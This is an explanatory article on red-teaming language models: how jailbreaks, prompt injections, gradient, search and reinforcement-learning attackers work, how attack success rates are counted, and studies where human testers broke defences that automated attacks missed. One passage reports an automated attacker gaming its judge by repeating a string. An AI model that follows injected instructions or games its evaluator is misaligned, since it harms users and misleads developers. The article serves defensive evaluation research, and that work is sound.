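# Human and automated attacks on language models: when automated tests understate risk, and how to calibrate them against human transcripts

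## Red teaming and the two kinds of attacker

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red-team their models before release and often afterwards. They look for inputs that make a model insult its user, explain how to hurt people, leak private data or, where the model can operate other software, take actions that nobody authorised. The attackers can be people or programs, and more and more of the programs are themselves language models. A developer who tests mainly with programs assumes that the results predict what people could do to the same model, and the evidence for this is mixed.

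### The defences of a deployed model

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further to decline certain requests or answer them safely. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly.

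The developer of an application writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages. A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only banking. To make such instructions harder to override, OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions by their source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this "instruction hierarchy", in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool, such as a web search, ranks lowest.

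Filters add another layer of defense. They are separate classifiers that check the user's input before it reaches the main model, or the model's output before it reaches the user, and replace whatever they flag with a stock refusal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) credit filters with stopping unsophisticated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. But a filter is usually a neural network too, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both the filter and the main model.

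This is hard to get right partly because language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, as NIST (2025), the American standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks. When a model is told to summarise an email, it receives the instruction and the email in the same stream of text, so a sentence in the email can also work as an instruction. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data.

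### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer forbids. For example, if a developer has trained a children's tutor never to use rude words, a child who asks for a pirate story in the hope that the captain will swear is attempting a jailbreak. Serious cases work the same way but involve weapons, drugs or malicious software. NIST groups manual jailbreak techniques by the weakness they exploit. Some, like role-play, exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. Others put the request into a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

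A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against those of its developer or user. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. Wallace and colleagues train on harmless cases in which a system message tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker, who can write only the user's message, tries to extract it. An indirect injection is placed in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and its author may never interact with the model. One research group used this technique to make Bing's chatbot deny that Albert Einstein had won the Nobel Prize, according to SC Magazine's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*.

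The line between jailbreaks and direct injections is blurry, since the user types both and one message can be both. A jailbreak targets a ban on content, while a direct injection may override an instruction as harmless as a formatting rule. Indirect injection differs more from both, because the user is often the victim. Nasr and colleagues list stealing private data, deleting files and sending unauthorised emails as typical aims. These matter most for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools and so can reach files and mailboxes.

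### Two beginnings in 2022

Both styles of testing are older than language models, but two papers from 2022 did much to shape each. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew after hostile users goaded it into posting racist and sexually charged tweets. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. Perez and colleagues argued that hand-written tests cost too much to be numerous or varied enough to catch such oversights, so they had a language model write the tests. In their procedure, an attacker model generates a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier decides whether the answer is offensive.

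The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Given only a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, the attacker model produced half a million, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the share rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on a single weakness: asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

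A gentler training setting produced questions about as varied and as hard for the chatbot as those written by paid human adversaries in an earlier dataset. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models probe different failures, and they offered their method as a complement to manual testing.

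Later that year Anthropic published the human counterpart. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. The assistant ran on models of three sizes with four levels of protection. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. (Success here rested on the attackers' own ratings and on a scoring model, and reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about it.)

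About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some people were much more effective than others. A few worked like scripts, filling one template with different words to get through more tasks. The dataset was large but incomplete. When Anthropic's own staff attacked the models informally, they found that role-play worked on the model trained with human feedback, and the dataset contained no attacks of that kind.

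A prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless had looked like a good defence in earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts, but it made no discernible difference against people in conversation. Ganguli and colleagues tentatively suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the crowdworkers.

### Automated attackers

What an attacking program can do to a model depends on its access to that model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute anything from them, from two kinds of black-box access. In the first, the attacker sends inputs and receives the probabilities of possible outputs. In the second, the attacker receives only the output, which is roughly the access the public has. Indirect injection also requires control over a document or page that the model will read.

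The simplest automated test is a static suite, a fixed list of attack prompts that a developer replays against each target. Running it requires only sending text and reading the reply. The prompts usually come from earlier research, so they worked against some model once. It is less clear how much we can learn from them about a new model, since its developer may have trained it on the same prompts or similar ones.

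Gradient optimisation, at the other extreme, needs white-box access. The attacker picks a measurable aim, such as making the reply open with a word of agreement, and adds a short string to the request. The attacker then computes which changes to the string would make that opening more probable, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The result often reads as gibberish and is slow to produce. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best-known method, GCG, takes 500 rounds of 512 queries (256,000 in total) to optimise a string of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They regard current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways the computation does not predict. An outsider can run such an attack only on a model whose parameters are public, though NIST notes that strings found on such models sometimes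 work on closed models too.

Search methods work on ordinary text without using gradients. The program keeps a pool of candidate attacks and scores them, a language model proposes variants of the better ones, and the process repeats. This requires only access to the target's output and a judge, meaning a person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. More detailed feedback helps guide the search. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters this way, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score.

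A prompted attacker model is a general-purpose language model that a tester has told to attack another one. It writes an attempt, reads the reply and writes another, and it needs only query access. Such attackers can hold a conversation. Crescendo, a technique that NIST describes, opens with innocuous questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden one. It started as a manual attack, and its inventors then had a language model write the prompts.

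Reinforcement learning updates the attacker's parameters after each success or failure, instead of only revising its prompts, so the attacker gets better at attacking in general or, as with the "invisible" questions, at one trick. Developers have tried several ways to prevent that narrowness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an extra reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues built at OpenAI, learns by self-play against a group of defending models that are training at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a valid break, and the defenders earn theirs for resisting and for finishing their assigned task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, and a varied group of defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. *Learning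 to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also treats training attackers and defenders together as a way to make models more robust.

GPT-Red works without the target's parameters. It gets a limited number of queries, the latest user message and the original text of the file or tool result it may alter. Sometimes it also gets the target's full working record and token probabilities, which outsiders attacking a commercial product would not usually see. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

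An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its next attempt based on the target's responses or defences. A static test suite never adapts, but other automated methods can, to very different degrees. A generic attack algorithm may adapt little if nobody has tuned it to the target's defence.

### Human attackers

Companies use both in-house red teams and hired outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms among the outsiders, whom OpenAI chooses to suit the product. OpenAI prioritized fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Hired testers may work on a model before it has any safety measures, when it has some of them, or when the product is finished. Tests of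 an early version can show what the model is capable of, but not what the defended product would let through.

Competitions and bounties attract different people. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) mentions the public contest at DEFCON, a hackers' convention. Bounty hunters look for faults, hoping for a reward for each one they report. Such rewards depend on success, whereas Ganguli's crowdworkers were paid per batch of conversations whether or not the model broke, which partly explains the templates.

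The tests are ultimately about real attackers, who include ordinary users and criminals. Ordinary users attack models out of curiosity, boredom or irritation, and a crowd of them can succeed, as happened with Tay. Criminals have more definite aims. SC Magazine reports that sellers have advertised jailbroken or purpose-built models, such as FraudGPT and WormGPT, to hackers online. Nobody can recruit a representative sample of criminals, so every test uses stand-ins. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate vulnerabilities "accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

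### Why developers automate, and why they still hire people

Cost is the obvious reason to automate, though human attacks are not always expensive. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than two dollars an attack. Skilled people cost far more, and Ahmad and colleagues say external red teaming takes a lot of time and money. Red teaming also requires testers to spend their days thinking like an adversary and reading unpleasant material, which can harm them.

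Speed and volume probably matter more. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced that attacker, explains that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and cannot supply enough varied attacks for a model to learn from. A developer can also repeat a fixed or scripted test on successive versions of a model and compare the results, which is hard to do with a team of people who have learnt something between rounds.

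Human testers are useful because they find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Others found that "visual synonyms" got sexual imagery past the defences of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators. The testers' expertise also matters. Ganguli and colleagues said they did not know whether their crowdworkers could judge if instructions for making a weapon or a drug were any good. Outside testers have less of a stake in a favourable result, although Ahmad and colleagues note that some have research or business interests in early access.

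OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. GPT-Red is much stronger than any automated attacker available then, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party testers alongside it.

In practice, human and automated testing build on each other. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that human testers had written in areas such as misinformation and self-harm, and had GPT-4 generate many similar ones. A classifier, also based on GPT-4, then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each forbidden request or reworded it enough. OpenAI could easily repeat this test on later versions, but it covered only the areas its testers had happened to examine.

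## What it means for a test to underestimate risk

Suppose a program attacks a model in ten scenarios, each pairing one target system with one attacker goal, and succeeds in six. To call that result an underestimate, we need to know how many of the ten scenarios human attackers would succeed in. But researchers count success in several ways, usually calling all of them attack success rate (ASR), and the choice can determine whether people or programs have the higher rate.

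### Four ways to count success

The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. An attacker who succeeds in 30 of 1,000 attempts has a rate of 3%, even if all 30 successes came from the same scenario.

Success within budget k is the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once in k attempts. Individual success is this share for one person, where k is the number of attempts that person makes on each scenario. Collective success is the share of scenarios that at least one member of a group breaks. It is never lower than the individual success of the group's best member, and it never falls as more people join.

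Success per attempt and success per scenario are easy to confuse because both are called ASR. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people attacked six models behind a defence called MELON, and between 0% and 2.4% of their submissions succeeded, depending on the model. The search program broke between 71% and 95% of its scenarios behind the same defence, though mostly on other models. Comparing these figures directly makes the people look much less effective, yet they collectively broke more of the 29 scenarios that both sides attempted than the program did. Participants also had a reason to keep submitting after a success, because the shortest working prompt in each challenge won $200, and every failed attempt at a shorter one lowered the per-attempt rate.

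### From one attempt to many

If each attempt on a scenario succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack with p = 1%. Its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% over 90 attempts, although the attack itself is no better.

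With pᵢ as the chance that one attempt on scenario i succeeds, and the same number of attempts on every scenario, the four measures have these expected values:

| Measure | Expected value (averages are over scenarios) |
|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | average of pᵢ |
| Success within budget k | average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k |
| Individual success of person j | average of 1 − (1 − pᵢⱼ)^k, where pᵢⱼ is that person's own chance |
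| Collective success of m people | average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ₁)^k × … × (1 − pᵢₘ)^k |

Substituting a test's per-attempt rate for p gives the correct success rate at every budget only if p is the same in every scenario. With 20 attempts, raising p from 0 to 5% raises the chance of a break from 0 to 64%, while raising it from 5% to 10% adds another 24 points. An easy scenario's high p therefore adds less to the average success rate than a hard scenario's low p takes away, so the substitution overstates success whenever p differs between scenarios.

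Real scenarios differ a lot in how likely an attack is to succeed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it shrank much more slowly for most models, because attempts on some requests were extremely unlikely to succeed. One small model, Llama 3 8B, was jailbroken on every request within the attempt budget, and its average did not show this slow decline.

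Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini changed with the number of attempts. An attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM with one attempt but better with 15.

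A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that many forbidden behaviours never appeared in 100 attempts, so the statistical model needed an extra group of scenarios with p = 0. But 100 failed attempts do not prove that p is zero, because a scenario with p = 1% will produce no successes in 100 attempts more than a third of the time.

### An invented example

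If 100 people each make 20 attempts on every scenario, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5%, then each person breaks about 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%, of the scenarios. Together they make 2,000 attempts on each scenario and break nearly all the scenarios.

Suppose a program has a 5% chance of success per attempt on six scenarios out of ten and no chance on the other four. Its average success rate is 3% per attempt, six times the human rate. With 3% in the formula, we would predict that 800 attempts break nearly every scenario. They would break only 60%, and even 800,000 attempts would break no more, because the program has no chance on the rest.

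| Measure | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| One attacker, 20 attempts per scenario | 9.5% | 38.5% |
| 800 attempts per scenario (40 people or one program) | 98.2% | 60% |
| 2,000 attempts per scenario (100 people or one program) | nearly 100% | 60% |

In the first two rows, the program breaks more scenarios than people do, and in the others it breaks fewer. Ten people are enough to overtake it, since their 200 attempts per scenario break 63% of the scenarios.

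Suppose instead that the program had a 0.1% chance on the four hard scenarios. Its per-attempt rate would barely move, from 3% to 3.04%, but 800 attempts would break 82% of the scenarios and 5,000 would break nearly all. A developer could fix this program's shortfall by running it for longer, whereas the original program needs different attacks. The developer could hardly tell the two cases apart from the per-attempt rate.

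The example treats all attempts as independent, but real people often try the same ideas, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with their templates. When one of these ideas fails, it tends to fail for everyone, so a real group would break fewer scenarios than the formula predicts.

Some attackers need an exploit that works reliably, such as one hidden in a web page that many people's assistants will read. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a measure that suits this case, the share of requests on which all k attempts succeed. This share is the average of pᵢ^k, so it falls as k grows. For the invented program, it is 0.15% at two attempts.

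### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when success rates can support a conclusion about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the probability that a model complies at least once in 50 tries with a certain kind of request. They argue that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities (conceptual coherence) and if each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

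One paper reported 89% success for its own method, which varies a model's sampling settings, against 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But it drew 392 replies to each request for the new method and picked the most promising one, while GCG got only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply will succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

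Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best of them on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should at least do better than the plain request repeated as many times.

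They also found a real case that resembles the invented program. On the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% across most sampling settings, while the success rate within 49 replies rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and those small chances add up over many tries.

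The validity of a measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. If α is the true success rate, and the judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures as successes, the reported rate will average T × α + F × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both of two models truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. This could happen, for example, if the judge has T = 76% and F = 16% on one model, and T = 90% and F = 30% on the other. A comparison between human and automated attacks can therefore be unfair even with the same judge, because the judge may make different mistakes on their different styles of attack.

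More attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, 800 attempts on a scenario that nobody can break will almost certainly produce at least one false success. The invented program would then appear to break all ten scenarios.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues took a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

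Nguyen and colleagues tested this argument by running eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests. Translating the requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model also scored how specific and convincing the reply was. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the targets, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. In another test on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for a fictional-scenario attack. When both were allowed at most five replies per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or validate their model judge, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but gaps of this size are hard to dismiss.

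A 2024 workshop paper from the same group, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, went further and argued that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. That seems too strict for some cases. If a program fails in 800 attempts and a person with the same access succeeds within 20, as scored by a reliable judge, the program's extra attempts strengthen the conclusion that the person did better on that scenario. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that serves as an existence proof. For example, one verified human break shows that a scenario can be broken, whatever the success rates.

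### The claim, premise by premise

With the measures separated, the claim that an automated test underestimates what people can do looks like this:

1. There is a defined group of people, the reference attackers, whose success matters.
2. The developer takes the automated figure as an estimate of what this group would achieve, on a stated measure.
3. The automated figure is lower than the group's success when both attack the same target for the same goal, with the same access, judge and budget.
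4. Therefore the automated test underestimates the group's success.

The choice of reference attackers can determine whether a test counts as underestimating risk. Nasr and colleagues warn that the average participant in an open competition is a misleading benchmark, since many entrants are inexperienced or resubmit the same attack. But the collective success of several hundred people is a very demanding benchmark. The right choice depends on how attacks spread. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, everyone who reads it can use it, so collective success is a sensible measure. An attack on one company's private system may never spread, so the success of a single determined person matters more there. In either case, the definition has to include the size of the group, as the difference between ten people and one in the invented example shows. Real attackers can also use automated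 tools, so a reference group that works only by hand may be too weak.

An automated test can be said to underestimate risk when a developer takes its low success rate as a sign that people will also fail to break the model. Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can fully justify this reading, because when attacks fail, the evaluation has only failed to prove that the defence is broken. Some developers instead use the result to compare two versions of a model. A rate that is too low then does little harm as long as it is too low by the same amount each time, which is doubtful if the developer trained the newer version on the test prompts. Others treat the result as a list of known failures, so they read "60% broken" as at least 60% and should not be surprised when people break more.

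It is hard to test human and automated attackers under equal conditions, and the differences can favour either side. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants did not know whether a defence was present, while the search program received the filter's confidence score. The platform credited participants only if the agent also finished its user's task, a stricter requirement than the program faced, so the researchers considered only the attacker's goal when reporting human successes. Programs can also exploit a judge's faults. In one test, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning earned a high score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed nothing useful about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

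Budget is the most awkward condition to match because a person's attempt isn't equivalent to a program's. A person may spend ten minutes on one message while a program sends hundreds. Which attacker does better can therefore depend on whether both get the same number of attempts, the same amount of time or the same amount of money. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker who needs more attempts may still be quicker.

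Human and automated attackers should have equal budgets if the aim is to find out whether people are better attackers than programs. But a developer who wants to know what will happen after release should consider the budgets that real attackers have. Feng and colleagues argue that tests with one or a few attempts underestimate "real-world risk" because attackers can automate thousands. Their argument does not depend on people being better attackers than programs. A test can therefore underestimate risk because its attacker is weak or because it stops too early, and each cause needs its own evidence.

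### From success to risk

Even an accurate success rate is only one part of risk. The expected harm from a scenario is roughly the number of people who attempt it, times the chance that each succeeds with the effort they make, times the harm each success does. If 10,000 bored users try to make a chatbot swear and 10% succeed, the 1,000 successes do little harm. If five people seek help with a weapon and each has a 1% chance of getting it, the expected number of successes is only 0.05, but the risk may be far greater. Averaging success rates across scenarios gives the two cases equal weight, so an automated test that misses only the weapon scenario can come close to the human success rate and still miss most of the danger.

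Feng and colleagues use "risk" to mean the success rate at a large number of attempts. This is the chance of success for someone who makes that many attempts, so estimating the actual risk also requires knowing how many people make that many. A company that suspends accounts after repeated refusals may limit most attackers to a few tries, whereas someone with a copy of an open model can keep trying indefinitely.

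The harm done by a successful attack is even harder to establish. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a high score from a judge is not evidence of realised harm, since a reply can comply with a request and still be wrong, vague or useless. They recommend separately reporting compliance, severity, the resources the attack requires and its sensitivity to settings, along with a curve of success against the number of attempts.

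## Studies in which people broke what automated attacks did not

By 2024, several research groups had published defences that automated attacks almost never got past. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave four such defences to professional red teamers, who broke each one on more than half of the requests. In 2025, participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke every scenario that a search program had also attempted. The same year, someone found a single method that defeated a set of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic had tested similar filters on thousands of machine-generated prompts. The three cases differ greatly in how fairly they compare people with programs.

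### Scale AI's red teamers

Li and colleagues worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and red teaming to AI developers. The great majority of their red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All the red teamers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

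All four defences protected versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. RR and Cygnet alter the model's internal activity when it moves towards harmful content, and RR often turned the rest of the reply into gibberish. LAT trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs that internal activity. DERTA trains it to break off and refuse partway through a harmful reply. Cygnet was a closed product from Gray Swan AI, and the other three were open.

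The red teamers tried to get answers to 240 HarmBench requests through a chat window, without access to the model's parameters or probabilities. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second person tried, and if a reviewer rejected an apparent success, another red teamer tried. None of them knew what the others had attempted. The human figures therefore give the combined success of everyone who tried a request, usually one to three people.

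Li and colleagues ran six published automated attacks with their default settings. One was Perez and colleagues' 2022 method of asking a model for test questions. Two others, including GCG, used the target model's parameters. Some attacks refined the message over many rounds, but all six had to succeed with a single message and no prior conversation.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
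|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The gap is largest in the LAT and Cygnet rows, but the Cygnet row needs the most caution. Li and colleagues took its 0% for automated attacks from the developers' own paper, which may have used a different system prompt, instead of running the attacks themselves. For LAT, they ran both the human and automated attacks. People succeeded on about 181 of the 240 requests, while the six programs together succeeded on 24.

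A developer comparing these defences by their automated results would have drawn some wrong conclusions. Cygnet looked safer than RR, but people broke it more often. RR and LAT looked almost equally good, but people broke LAT on about 57 more requests than RR. The automated attacks ranked the three open defences in the same order as people did, so their results had some value as a ranking, but they were a very poor guide to how often people would succeed.

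The automated attacks were also less successful than people at eliciting harassment and bullying. A developer who used the automated results to decide which subjects needed more work could have overlooked that subject.

Successful attacks took people 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The study allowed 30 minutes, but someone who wanted a particular answer could spend far longer, so even the human success rates may understate the risk from a determined attacker.

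#### Conversations and single messages

Successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn in 91.6% of cases. Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations from the whole project. They contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each.

This fits the idea that the defences had learnt to refuse isolated messages and were weaker in a longer exchange. But nobody asked the red teamers to try a single message first. People tend to hold a conversation when given a chat window, so some of their attacks might have worked in one turn. Li and colleagues suggest testing this by limiting people to one turn or by condensing their successful conversations into single messages.

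#### Recovering knowledge that a model had unlearned

Li and colleagues also attacked RMU, a machine unlearning method that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. They rewrote 43 multiple-choice questions, about biology that could help with both medicine and weapons, as open questions and tested whether an attacker could still extract the answers.

The red teamers had no training in biosecurity and struggled with the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues removed it. People could work on whichever questions they liked until the group had spent 240 hours, an average of more than five and a half hours per question. They recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. Of the successful attacks, 85.7% took more than one turn.

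These 11 questions are weaker evidence than the HarmBench results. The sample is small, the people had much more time, and the researchers graded the answers by hand because the usual judge could not assess technical biology. People still succeeded less often on these questions than against any HarmBench defence. Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs some knowledge of a technical field to extract more of it from a model.

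#### How unequal the conditions were

Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior. People could hold conversations and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies, while the programs could do neither. The people had a time limit, while the programs had a limit on steps or computing. The human attacks also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

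Other differences favoured the programs, two of which could read the model's parameters. The grading was also stricter for people. A human jailbreak counted only if the red teamer, a separate reviewer and GPT-4o, the final judge, all accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks the reviewers had approved. An automated jailbreak needed approval only from GPT-4o and one person. Lenient grading of the human attacks therefore cannot explain gaps of 40 or 65 points.

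The more serious problem is the choice of automated attacks. The automated version of Crescendo, which works through gradual conversations, was the closest match to what the red teamers did, but Li and colleagues left it out because its inventors had not released the code. Without it or something similar, the experiment cannot show how much of the red teamers' advantage came from being human and how much came from having a conversation.

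Some later evidence also suggests that the programs were weak. RR, a defence based on circuit breakers, stopped nearly all of the six programs in 2024. A year later, Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against circuit breakers, and it succeeded on 100% of their HarmBench tests, though it had access to token probabilities that the red teamers lacked. The Scale AI results are best read as a finding about the standard automated tests of 2024, which made these defences look much safer than they were.

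### A competition and a search program

The automated attacker in the Nasr study was much stronger, which makes its comparison with people more informative. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges built on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office and travel tasks while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. For example, when a user asks who is attending a meeting, the attacker might have planted text in the calendar entry to make the agent email a stranger.

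Participants typed text into a web page, submitted it, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool use. The platform reported whether the attack had worked, and participants could revise the text and try again. The search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to write new attempts, and another model to score each one from 1 to 10 and comment on it. The program could make up to 800 queries in each scenario.

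People and the program both attempted 29 scenarios. Every scenario was broken by at least one person, while the program broke 20 (69%).

The individual results are much closer to the program's. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, which is about 22 scenarios, or two more than the program. The program did better than the other two, even though all three were probably keener than the average entrant, given that they attempted everything. On this evidence, the search program would have given a developer a fairly good estimate of the risk from a single attacker, but it would have missed nine scenarios that a crowd could break.

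Nasr and colleagues also found that people needed fewer queries, but this depends on how the queries are counted. They measured people's collective success at each query budget, with up to about 500 people attempting each scenario. Counting only the successful person's queries leaves out everyone else's failures, so one person might succeed in fifty queries while others use thousands without success. The individual's count is still the relevant one for a company that monitors each account separately, because each attacker would send relatively few queries.

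The program, in contrast, had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs and that most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. More queries in the same run would therefore probably have helped little, but several fresh starts might have helped a lot. With one run per scenario, we can't tell whether the program was unlucky in the other nine scenarios or, like the invented program, had no chance in them.

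On a larger set of 80 AgentDojo tasks, the search program broke 99% when it attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% when it attacked GPT-5 Mini. Both models were behind a defence called Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so that the model gives it more weight. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several parallel runs, would achieve a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

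Uneven effort weakens the comparison between individuals. Someone who made three quick attempts at one scenario and 60 at another counts as having attempted both. The prizes made this worse. A first success with a 100-token prompt earned 4,900 of a possible 5,000 points, which encouraged people to move on to the next challenge, but the $200 prize for the shortest working prompt encouraged them to keep shortening a prompt that already worked. Nasr and colleagues say that equal numbers of attempts would have given a more reliable result.

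#### The rates per submission

The study's appendix gives a very different impression of the human attackers. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini defended by prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, 43.7% succeeded. Most of the other success rates lie between these two, and many are below 10%.

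Even at the lowest of these rates, a group can have a collective success rate of 100%. At 0.2% per submission, 150 people making ten independent attempts each would together have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The success rates are also a questionable measure of the defences. The appendix lists 30 pairs of rates, each with and without a defence on the same model and task. In 17 of the pairs, submissions succeeded more often with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, and 9.3% succeeded without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because people came to one version with a prompt that had already worked on the other, rather than because the filter helped the attackers. Either way, the success rate per submission depends heavily on who was submitting and when.

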